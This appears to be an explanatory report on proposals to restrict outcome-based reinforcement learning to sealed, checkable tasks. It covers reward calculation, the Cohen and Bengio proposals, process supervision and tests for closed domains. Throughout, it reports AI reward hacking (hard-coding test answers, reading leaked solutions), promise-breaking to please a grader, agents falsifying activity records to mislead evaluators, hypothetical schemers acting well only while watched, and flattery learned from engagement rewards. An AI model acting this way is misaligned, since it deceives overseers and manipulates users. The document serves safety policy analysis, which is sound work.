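# Restricting outcome-based reinforcement learning to closed, checkable tasks: the safety case, the cost to developers and enforcement

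## Outcome rewards and the training that the proposals would forbid

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and training then adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge, and reinforcement learning then makes it better at completing tasks such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet.

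In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward is a score that depends on what the model's actions brought about. Developers can attach it to almost any result, such as a sale or a proof that a checking program accepts. Some AI safety researchers want to allow rewards for results inside sealed, checkable exercises but rule out rewards for revenue, user engagement and other results among real people. They fear that a model trained on real-world results over long periods would learn to pursue them by means nobody approved, and to hide that it was doing so. The idea does not come from a single organisation, and the proposals differ in what they would forbid.

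### From attempt to update

Suppose a firm wants a coding agent to maintain its web shop. The agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person directing each one. The checkout page starts rejecting valid discount codes, and the agent has to fix it.

How does a developer train a model to do this well? A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence set out the procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models whose training data and code it also released. The model attempts the same task several times, from 8 to 128 depending on the subject. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. A verifier gives each finished attempt one score, and the training program turns the scores into "advantages":

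A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the discount bug. Two pass the shop's tests and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make the words of the two successful attempts more probable and the words of the other six less probable. If all eight attempts had the same score, there would be nothing to compare, and the team discards such groups.

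Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether the step was good or bad. If the agent fixed the bug but also switched off an error log, the update makes both actions more likely. Over thousands of attempts, the effect of an accidental step should average out, since it appears in failures about as often as in successes. But a step that reliably raises the score continues to be reinforced, whether or not anyone at the firm would have approved of it.

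An episode is the series of actions for which the model earns one reward, and its length is the training horizon. For the discount bug, the episode ends when the agent submits its fix. Episodes have been getting longer. Those in *K2-Horizon* could run to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), while *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports reinforcement learning at a million tokens, with the state of the agent's workspace saved along the way. Learning from long episodes is inefficient. Pre-training corrects the model at every word, whereas an outcome reward may supply one number after hours of work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

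### Judging results and judging steps

A developer can instead use process-based supervision, in which an overseer judges each action or step on its merits without waiting for the result. Ought, a research organisation that favours this approach, gives the example of an AI system that advises a business. With outcome-based training, the adviser learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so it learns to choose what looks good in hindsight. Process-based training teaches it to choose what looks good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each choice.

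Ought gives two reasons for preferring foresight. It works for tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as a forecast for the next thirty years, and it leaves no measure of results for the system to game. Ought concedes that a developer can almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system on that metric. Supervisors are also fallible, and an agent rewarded for a reviewer's approval may learn to write tidy-looking changes and reassuring explanations. But nothing that happens after the review can increase its reward, which is the main attraction for people worried about models with long-range plans.

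The web shop's developer could reward the agent in any of four ways:

| Reward | Where the score comes from | Episode | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program runs the changed code in a sealed copy of the shop | Minutes | Outcome-based, with a fixed check |
| Reviewer's approval | An engineer reads each change before it goes live | One change | Process-based |
| User reports in the first hour | Real customers complain, or don't | About an hour | Outcome-based, on an open-world metric |
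| Quarterly revenue | Real customers buy, or don't | Three months | Outcome-based, on an open-world metric |

An open-world metric is a measurement of real people, markets or systems that a developer uses as a reward, such as revenue, retention or clicks. All the proposals permit unit tests as rewards and object to revenue. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two. If the engineer waits a week to see whether sales rise before giving a verdict, the approval becomes an outcome reward, even though the form on the screen is the same. Training on the first hour of user reports is close to existing commercial practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model at the company Cursor that learns from its users' reactions, usually within an hour of an edit.

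Quarterly revenue is also hard to use in the calculation above, because that calculation compares several attempts at the same task. The firm can run the discount fix eight times in eight copies of the shop, but it can run the shop's first quarter only once. To compare attempts, it would have to split its customers between versions of the agent or buy many shops. A ban on revenue rewards may therefore hold developers back little at first, and more as they find ways around this problem.

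### Verifiable rewards and closed domains

A verifiable reward is one that a fixed check computes, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a known answer. In the simplest form, given in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains as mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict what human raters would like, and the first model could exploit the second one's mistakes. A fixed check removes that weakness. According to the *Guide*, the only remaining failure is a wrong answer that passes the check. For example, if the shop's tests try ten discount codes, an agent can pass by writing the ten expected results into the program without repairing it.

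*Soft-SVeRL* describes such rewards as "not directly manipulable" by the model. Whether that holds depends on the training environment as much as on the check. A closed domain is a training environment that the developer can reset, that touches no real people or systems, and that contains a check the model cannot alter. Many closed domains are replicas of something real. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports that start-ups copy the websites of delivery companies and sell the copies to AI labs for training, often for about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

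The definition includes conditions that training itself does not require. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a passage in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, named three properties that let a model practise a task. The environment must be resettable, it must allow a great many attempts, and some automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. An experiment on a steady stream of real shoppers could come close to meeting all three. Isolation from real people and a tamper-proof check are safety conditions, and a developer has less commercial reason to insist on them.

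Closed environments are also easy to get wrong. *K2-Horizon* put an access token in each agent's sandbox (a sealed-off workspace, in this case on Amazon's cloud servers) so that its agents could make more requests to GitHub, the site where programmers store code. By mistake, the token also opened the developers' private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. The same report shows that a task can have a checkable answer without a closed environment, or a closed environment without a checkable answer. Its search agent had to produce an answer that the developers already knew, but it looked for that answer on the live web. Its office-work agent stayed in a sandbox, but another language model judged the finished documents, which no fixed check could have done.

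### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and scheming

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, as the agent does when it writes in the ten expected discounts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, some at AI labs and some at start-ups that build training environments. The interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One researcher gave the examples of a model that looks up the solution and a model that opens a later version of the code in which the bug has already been fixed.

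A reward-seeking model is motivated by the reward or grade itself and not by the task it stands for. This motive is hard to detect because a model can learn a hack by trial and error without it, and a reward-seeking model can behave impeccably as long as its grader rewards what its developer wants. To test for it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. The model was a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader valued finishing the task above honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy broke an explicit promise in order to complete a coding task 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the second.

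Scheming is behaving well during training and tests in order to pursue other goals later. It overlaps with reward-seeking, because a model may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues point out that while a grader is present, both kinds of model act on what they believe it rewards, and their measurement does not distinguish the two. The difference matters once nobody is grading. A scheming shop agent would pass the tests and satisfy the reviewer for months, then act differently when the firm stopped reading its changes. The safety case for a restriction depends largely on the claim that open-world rewards, especially over long episodes, are more likely than unit tests to produce such a model.

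### Training practice in late 2026

By late 2026 reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was standard at the leading developers, though fixed checks supplied only part of the reward. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called it the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant method for models that reason at length before answering. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a shift in 2026 towards training many specialist models by reinforcement learning and merging them into one. Such recipes still rely heavily on programmers' tests and exact answers, but judgement by other models has spread. In *K2-Horizon*, published in November, only some of the rewards for the five specialists come from fixed rules; language models judge the office work and the search answers,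 and do part of the grading in the other three subjects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, while for the rest the model in training also serves as the judge and marks attempts against written criteria. The closed labs disclose less. Barber and Denain call training environments central to these labs' work and cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models covers all training after pre-training in one sentence and names no rewards. Outsiders can tell that verifiable rewards matter a great deal at these companies, but not exactly how much.

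### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone drafting or judging a restriction must first establish which version is being proposed. A ban on using quarterly revenue as a reward is a different policy from a ban on every reward that involves a real customer, and the two have different supporters. The drafter must then say whether a language model's verdict counts as a check, whether a task that uses live web search is still closed, and whether an hour of user reports counts as a test result or as a commercial outcome like revenue.

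Is the permitted training safer? The o3 result gives some reason for doubt, since that model came from a training run that was meant to raise capabilities and involved no shop or shareholders. What would developers give up, now and in a few years, and what could they use instead for work that no program can check?

The rule may also be hard to enforce. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that developers who release a research agent usually publish the model and its training data, but no specification of the reward that an outsider could rerun. An inspector given only the web-shop agent's model and training data would have no direct way to tell whether its developer had rewarded it for passing tests or for sales.

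## Choosing a version of the restriction

Proposals to restrict outcome rewards come in at least five versions, and a developer could comply with one while breaking another. The strictest forbids all reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable, including training on unit tests. The narrowest forbids only a few named rewards, such as user engagement. Supporters of different versions worry about different dangers, so a drafter has to decide which danger the rule should prevent before deciding how strict to make it.

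### No reinforcement learning for capability

The strictest version appeared in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2024, about three months after OpenAI announced its o1 model. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and RL for reinforcement learning.) The post opposes "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving hard problems so that it becomes better at solving them. It accepts models that only predict text. It also accepts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward, as long as this makes the model more helpful without making it much more capable. Developers may call these models repeatedly and connect them to tools.

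A model trained to imitate human writing has little pressure to outdo the people who wrote it, and it isn't rewarded for planning where its text will end up. Once the reward depends on the final answer, training favours planning, and human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. The model's written reasoning also becomes less trustworthy, because training reinforces any words that lead to a right answer, including words that carry information in a form people can't read.

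One commenter, a machine-learning researcher, asked why training on human feedback should be exempt, since it is also reinforcement learning. The author replied that planning ahead helps a model solve hard problems but does little to help it write text that a user will like. That answer fits chatbots better than agents, because an engineer who approves a large change to the web shop is rewarding the planning that went into it. The commenter also argued that training models to reason in writing makes them easier to supervise, so for the same overall ability, a weak text model that reasons in writing would be better than a strong one that reasons internally. The author would not treat the level of ability as fixed, and gave priority to keeping it below a dangerous level. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a ban would limit capabilities or only change how developers reach them.

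By late 2026 this version would require the leading developers to give up a standard stage of training. But its author wrote in the comments to *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* that training a model to accomplish things in the real world is far more dangerous than training it to solve difficult mathematical problems, which is in turn more dangerous than plain text prediction. Someone who holds that view could support a weaker rule as an improvement.

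### A model without goals

One option for developers who gave up capability-building rewards is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. The Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions.

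Bengio and colleagues' design would be trained with a fixed objective and a static set of data, with no feedback from the real world, to keep goals from developing. They worry that even an agent rewarded in a simulation might learn to tamper with its reward, so their design has no reward signal of that kind. But they allow that a narrow agent, such as one that drives a car, might be safe to operate if its abilities and permitted actions are limited enough. An agent that could only repair a web shop's checkout code might qualify, though probably not if it were built on a general-purpose language model.

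A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the design more exact. It requires that nothing in training reward, penalise, rank or select the model because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The requirement covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, and it applies to the choice between saved copies of a model as well as to the reward. Both details matter to a drafter, because a rule that covered only rewards from real customers would leave two routes open. The web shop's developer could train eight versions of the agent on unit tests alone, put each to work for a month and keep the one that sold the most, which would select for sales without rewarding them. Or the developer could reward the agent on a second model's forecast of quarterly revenue instead of the revenue itself.

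There is also a mathematical form. Let Q be the predictor, J(Q) the score that training gives it, and σ any reshuffling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities assigned before training. The training objective must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ.

For example, suppose a shop is choosing between two suppliers that look identical on all the evidence, and the model's forecast may sway the choice. An objective that gave predictors higher scores when their forecasts led the shop to the first supplier would give a different result if the suppliers changed places, so it would fail the condition. An objective that scored only accuracy would pass. Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to certify from a model's behaviour, so an inspector would need to see how the developer trained the model.

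In the design that Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety*, a separate program would hold the goal of fixing the shop's discount codes and propose a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt a service or open a new weakness, and the program compares these estimates with thresholds that people have set. To write the patch, Bengio and colleagues allow the program to consult an ordinary, untrusted agentic model, which their training requirement does not cover. A law based on that requirement would need a second rule for whatever writes the patches. The work is also unfinished, since they give only a list of requirements for converting source documents into training data.

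### No capable long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, focuses on how far ahead an agent plans. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract also lists mandatory reporting. The Center for AI Policy discussed the definition with Michael Cohen in a 2024 interview: a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer the plan it expects to best advance a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning over long episodes.

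They argue that people are a threat to a reward-maximising agent if they may at some point withhold its reward. An agent that plans far enough ahead, and is capable enough to succeed, does best by removing that threat. In the interview, Cohen reduced the argument to two premises: very advanced agents will be good at maximising reward, and maximising it fully means eliminating whatever could interrupt it. The first premise assumes that training on rewards produces a model that pursues reward. Whether this is true of language models is an empirical question, and the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that some of them pursue reward to a degree.

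The case for a ban rather than a testing regime depends on the further claim that nobody can safely test such an agent. A fully realistic test would give the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, and a dangerous agent might take it. A test with a fake opportunity works only while the agent believes the opportunity is real. An agent that recognises the test has a strong reason to behave well, because its developer will release it only if it passes. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that such tests work, but that all of them would be about agents that had been fooled, and none would apply to the first agent that wasn't.

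Events in 2026 support part of this. Lu and Bengio describe an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents believed that an automatic grader would examine records of their activity, though it checked only the final answer. The agents developed ways to make a record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. So agents do now reason about how evaluators will judge them, and sometimes prepare to mislead those evaluators. But the investigators found out, so the episode supports the claim that testing is becoming harder more strongly than the claim that it has become useless.

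A ban on "sufficiently capable" planners needs a measure of capability. Cohen suggested listing dangerous abilities and estimating the computing power and kind of training that would produce them. Systems trained with less computing power would be allowed, as would systems that only imitate people. Cohen was vague about the computing threshold, suggesting ten to the power of "20 something" operations and then perhaps "30 something". Cohen expected the ban to catch some harmless agents and was not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary.

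Length is just as loosely defined. The definition gives no number of hours or days, so a drafter would have to supply one. A task that takes three months is probably long and one that takes an hour is probably short, but it is unclear how to classify a software project that takes an agent a week.

Cohen has also designed an agent that would avoid the danger. It works in a sealed room with one person, and it values only the reward it receives during the current episode. When the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. This design resembles a closed domain with a short horizon. Cohen admitted to the Center for AI Policy that such an agent could not deal with the economy at high frequency. Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of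 control of AI* that short-sightedness, imitation of humans and deliberate pessimism can each address the problem, but that all three appear to make a system less capable, so countries would need to coordinate.

### Judging steps by default

The third version makes process-based supervision the normal way to train. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for this in 2022, citing the advantages of foresight and the way people already trust complicated work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed or fail. People could trust an AI system in the same way if its designers divided each long task into short ones that a person could judge separately.

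They worry about outcomes because a developer can't write down everything that people would object to, so any measure of results will sometimes make a bad result look good. As systems become more capable, they put more of their effort into raising the measure, and they will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easiest way to raise it. This could happen with a simple sales figure as easily as with a subtle measure.

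Ought did not call for a ban. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most systems to fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based. They thought the world would probably be in good shape if, around the time AI begins to transform society, most systems are largely process-based with small amounts of training on outcomes. "Largely" leaves a lot open. For example, in an intermediate design for their business adviser, when several options look equally good in advance, a second model chooses the one with the best predicted long-term results. A default in favour of process might permit this design, but the 2026 requirement for the Scientist AI would not if the predictions became a training signal.

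Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* took up the idea in 2023. It argued that human experts would still understand what an AI system does, because each step would have to be justified to them, and that they could penalise deception or resource gathering when it occurred as a step in a task. Anthropic described limiting training to processes as perhaps the simplest way to reduce many problems, and possibly the most promising route to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities". It also planned to study what goes wrong when developers mix process-based and outcome-based training, as most now do.

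Process-based supervision creates a safety risk when the overseer grades the model's private reasoning. The model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the overseer, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by safety researchers from several organisations, warns that people's ability to monitor such reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A drafter who chooses this version should therefore specify whether the overseer judges the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. For the web shop, the engineer could approve or reject each code change without scoring the notes the agent wrote to itself.

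### Short tasks with checkable results

In an online discussion of the monitorability paper in July 2025, one participant suggested that safety researchers had once opposed outcome-based training but had since given way. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that few had ever taken that position. Shah had no objection to outcome rewards for short tasks with verifiable results, but thought the choice between process and outcome mattered much more for long tasks whose success is hard to define. Shah still favoured process-based training for those tasks, and had recently worked on MONA, an experiment with that approach.

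This version fits current practice best, since it permits most of the training on code and mathematics that developers already do. It is also the least worked out, because Shah was stating a priority in a comment and a drafter would have to turn it into a rule. Shah contrasts short, checkable tasks with long, fuzzy ones. That leaves out long tasks that can be checked, such as a proof that takes several days of work but that a proof checker can verify, and short tasks that can't, such as writing a joke, since no program can settle whether it is funny. The long but checkable tasks are important because Moonshot AI reported in 2026 that it had used reinforcement learning on episodes of a million tokens.

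A safety researcher who worries about long-range planning would forbid a proof that takes several days, or require an overseer to judge it in stages. One who worries about faulty measurement would have less reason to object, because the proof checker is hard to fool however long the proof is. A drafter has to choose between these two concerns to settle this case.

### A list of forbidden metrics

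The narrowest version bans specific rewards. Engagement is the obvious candidate, and retention, clicks and revenue could be added. This version has no founding paper comparable to the article in *Science*. It fits consumer protection as well as AI safety, and lawmakers have already begun to regulate products built around engagement.

The case for restricting training on engagement doesn't depend on agents escaping control. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking may learn to flatter them, and Bengio and colleagues note that flattery can harm psychologically vulnerable users by confirming dangerous beliefs. Engagement is also easy to train on. Ought listed holding people's attention with videos and posts, and persuading them in short conversations, among the tasks where results arrive quickly and AI systems can readily surpass people. A limit on episode length would therefore miss much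 of the problem, because a model can learn to be compelling in a ten-minute conversation.

A list of banned rewards is weak because developers can choose a reward just outside it. If the list bans "time spent in the app", a developer can reward the number of messages or the share of users who return the next day. If it bans only measures of engagement, developers can still reward revenue, which is the reward that most worries supporters of the other versions.

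### The versions applied to the web shop

The web-shop agent has four possible rewards. Under the different versions, could its developer still use them?

| Version | Unit tests | Reviewer's approval | User reports in the first hour | Quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability-building reinforcement learning | No | Only if it adds little capability | No | No |
| Scientist AI, for its own predictor | No | No | No | No |
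| No capable long-term planners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for a sufficiently capable agent |
| Process-based by default | Only as an exception | Yes, if it comes before the results | Only as an exception | Only as an exception |
| Outcome rewards for short, verifiable tasks | Yes | Yes | Unclear: short, but hard to verify | No |
| Ban on listed metrics | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless listed | Yes, unless listed |

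Most versions of the restriction permit training on unit tests, and most restrict training on revenue. The exceptions are the strictest version, which would forbid the tests, and a list of restricted outcomes that covers only engagement, which would permit revenue. The remaining versions differ most clearly on user reports. Cohen and colleagues' ban would permit training on these because an hour is a short time horizon, although the reports come from real customers and the agent could improve its score by hiding the complaint button.

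The disagreements arise because the versions limit different things. The ban on long-term planners and Shah's distinction both limit the horizon, and Shah's adds a condition about checking. The Scientist AI and Cohen's sealed room limit the environment by cutting the reward off from the outside world. Only the list limits the metric. The ban on capability-building depends on the purpose and effect of training, whatever the episode's length. Process-based supervision restricts what the overseer may know when scoring, which has much the same effect as a very short horizon.

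The versions of the restriction would treat a simulated shop differently. Suppose a developer builds a sealed copy of a shop with artificial customers, runs a quarter of trading in an hour, and uses simulated revenue as the reward. A limit on the environment would permit this, because no real person is involved and the developer can reset the shop and repeat the quarter as often as training requires. A limit on planning would forbid it for a capable agent, because the agent would learn to pursue a goal over three months of simulated time. Under a limit on the metric, the answer would depend on whether simulated revenue counts as revenue.

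None of the versions alone confines outcome rewards to closed, checkable tasks. Shah's comes closest, but it doesn't mention the environment, and a program can also check results from the open world, such as the shop's bank balance. A drafter who wants that restriction could start from Shah's permission for short, verifiable tasks and also require a sealed environment. The Scientist AI work's wording on predicted consequences and on selection would close two more gaps, but it would have to apply only to consequences outside the sealed environment, or it would forbid the unit tests too. A list of metrics would then serve as a backstop, mainly for cases where the developer and the regulator disagree about what is sealed.

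### Adoption by laboratories

No frontier laboratory appears to have adopted any of these versions as a binding rule. The nearest case is LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which has set the requirement on consequences for its own predictor. It has published a design, not a finished system. Anthropic stated a belief about process-oriented learning in 2023 but did not promise to train its models that way.

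Developers' publications suggest that they have not adopted the stricter versions. DeepSeek and the *K2-Horizon* team reward models for results, and Cursor trains on the reactions of real users. Lu and Bengio imply that current frontier models in general are rewarded according to the effects of their outputs after deployment, though they give no evidence about particular laboratories. Adoption of the narrower versions is harder to rule out, because a closed laboratory could be avoiding engagement rewards, or limiting its outcome rewards to short coding tasks, without outsiders being able to confirm it.

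## Deciding which rewards count as closed

To apply the definition of a closed domain to a training plan, a reviewer can ask whether the plan meets each of the three conditions (a reset, no real people or systems, and a tamper-proof check). The reviewer can also ask whether the reward is fixed when the episode ends and whether there is a point at which the task is done.

### Five tests

AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators*, a guide for developers, says a reset has to restore databases, running processes, queues, clocks, caches and the agent's own memory as well as files. If a background program keeps running after the web shop's files are restored, it can change them again, and the next attempt starts from a different state. A reset also can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent sent to a real address while testing the checkout. A reviewer can run the same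 scripted actions before and after a reset, compare the results, and look for any connections that lead outside the sandbox.

The model can get at a check by editing it or by reading the answer. AI Engineer describes a task in which the agent must look up a delivery date, and points out that the exercise is worthless if the environment's start-up messages include the date. A model can also get at a check by persuading it, which is possible whenever the check is another language model. Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, gives a definition that excludes persuasion. A task is "outcome-verifiable" if its reward has the form

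reward = φ(E(x, a))

where x is the request, a is the model's response, E is a fixed program that carries out the response in a sandbox, and φ is a fixed program that scores the state of the sandbox afterwards. Neither program changes as the model trains. A code change meets this definition when a test suite judges it, even though the code itself is free-form text. If a learned model works out the consequences or grades them, Gupta calls the outcome simulated, and would want an argument that the grader is hard to fool before anyone called the reward verifiable.

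The question about real people covers both whether training affects them and whether the reward measures them. The stray email affects someone, although the reward doesn't measure that person. If a developer scores the agent's replies against last year's customer records, the reward measures customers even though the training doesn't affect them. A rule that covered only effects would let that developer train on customers' behaviour indefinitely.

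If the reward isn't fixed when the episode ends, training can reward the model for influencing what happens afterwards. A proof checker avoids this because it will return the same result tomorrow as today. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one signal Meta tried for the chat characters it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which was whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. That score depends on what a person does after the model has finished its reply. Cohen's sealed room is designed to prevent this by ending the episode before the door opens.

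Finally, the task needs a point at which the agent can earn no more reward. Developers already distinguish episodes that reach an ending defined by the task from those they cut off, but a developer can write any deadline into a task, so the reviewer should check whether some result earns full marks. The shop agent earns full marks once the discount codes work, whereas an agent rewarded for each sale can always score higher by selling more, even if the quarter ends on a fixed date.

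### Eight rewards

| Reward source | Resets fully | Check out of reach | Free of real people | Fixed at the end | Has a finish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Hidden unit tests | Yes | Yes, while they stay hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Cloned business application | Yes, if background programs reset too | Yes, if a fixed program reads the final records | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a stated task | Closed on those conditions |
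| Simulated customers, rewarding sales | Yes | Not if a language model plays them | Yes, unless fitted to real customers' records | Yes | No | Sealed but not verifiable |
| Rubric graded by another model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sealed but not verifiable |
| Thumbs-up ratings | No | No | No | No | No | Open |
| Whether a user keeps an edit | No | No | No | Only after a waiting period | Yes | Open |
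| Ad clicks | No | No | No | No | No | Open |

A reward can pass all five tests without being a good one. AI Engineer cites τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The τ-bench paper acknowledges that its check of the final records can pass an agent that skipped a required confirmation. The clone of a booking system would still be closed if it used such a check, even though the check would be incomplete.

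Simulated customers and model-graded rubrics (lists of written criteria) are the hard cases, because no real person is involved but a language model may decide the score. Gupta calculates how easily this can go wrong with simulated customers. Suppose a fraction ε of them are gullible and give a manipulative answer a high score G, although it does them little good. Let W be the average benefit of the best honest answer and W† the benefit of the manipulative answer to everyone else. If the reward is the average score, manipulation earns more whenever

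ε > (W − W†) / (G − W†).

Suppose an honest product description scores 0.70, while an exaggerated one scores 0.69 with ordinary shoppers and 1 with gullible ones. The exaggerated description has the higher average score once gullible shoppers make up more than 0.01/0.31, or about 3%, of the crowd. Training with a simulated crowd that has four gullible shoppers in every hundred would therefore teach the agent to exaggerate.

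Gupta proposes discarding the highest and lowest scores before averaging. This preserves the ranking of answers if the gullible fraction is smaller than the fraction discarded and the honest answer is better by enough. It also requires a representative crowd to score every answer. Thumbs-up ratings in a real product don't meet this requirement, because only the person who received an answer rates it. A model that can recognise gullible users could exaggerate only to them, and the threshold would fall to zero.

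A developer can reward a model when a programmer keeps its edit, which resembles the signals that Cursor uses. This reward seems easier to defend as closed than a rating, because each edit has a clear end and gets a yes or a no, much like a unit test. But the programmer may keep a bad edit because its fault is hard to see, or may delete a good one a week later. The developer also has to choose how long to wait before scoring the edit, and a model that writes plausible code will score well if the wait is short.

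Ad clicks fail every test, and rewarding accurate predictions of clicks doesn't solve the problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a news recommender can improve its predictions by modeling its readers better or by changing who its readers are. If it drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, its accuracy goes up.

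### Where the model acts and what it is rewarded for

"Closed" can describe the place where a model acts or the result that earns its reward. The *K2-Horizon* search agent looked for known answers on the live web, so its result was closed but the place where it acted was open. A shop agent rewarded for sales to simulated customers acts in a closed setting, but the result it is rewarded for is open.

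These arrangements carry different risks. An agent on the live web may do damage while it trains, for instance by posting something or breaking into a site. A developer can reduce that risk by allowing it only to read pages or by giving it a stored copy of the web. The simulated shop does no damage during training, but it does little to address concerns about the goals the model learns, because the agent still practises selling. A drafter needs separate clauses on where the model may act and what may earn a reward, and should not rely on either clause to address both risks.

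In the reinforcement learning at Meta that Nie and colleagues describe, the model never talks to a user. It receives a stored fragment of a conversation and writes the next reply, which a second model scores. But the fragments came from real users' conversations, and the whole process was meant to raise engagement. A reviewer who looked only at where the model acts would miss both facts and consider the task closed.

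### Open-world results that nobody calls a reward

A developer can bring customers' behaviour into such an exercise by training the scoring model on it, as the chatbot company Chai did early on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply. In the simplest version, they labelled a reply engaging if the user answered it, then trained a small language model to predict the label. The finished scorer gives the same reply the same score every time and needs no contact with customers, so a hurried reviewer might mistake it for a fixed check.

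Nie and colleagues built similar predictors of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, but decided against using them directly as rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor gave higher scores to flattery and long answers. OpenAI, by contrast, included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

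Best-of-n selection uses a fitted scorer without training the chatbot. The chatbot writes n replies, the scorer ranks them and the user sees only the top one. Irvine and colleagues chose this method because it was quick. In live trials, it lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Even a small n can change what users see. If 5% of the chatbot's replies are flattering and the scorer always ranks flattering replies highest, a user who receives the best of four will see a flattering reply about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). A rule about training would not apply, because the chatbot's weights never change.

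If the developer saves the winning replies and trains the model to imitate them, the preference does enter the weights. Meta kept its predictors of user behaviour for this purpose, as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for the training set. Developers usually call the step fine-tuning, and a lawyer might accept that it isn't reinforcement learning. The mathematics says otherwise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* writes the objective for training on successes alone as

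J(π) = Σ μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ),

where τ is a conversation, μ(τ) is the probability that the old model produced it, R(τ) is its reward and π(τ) is the probability that the new model would produce it.

 

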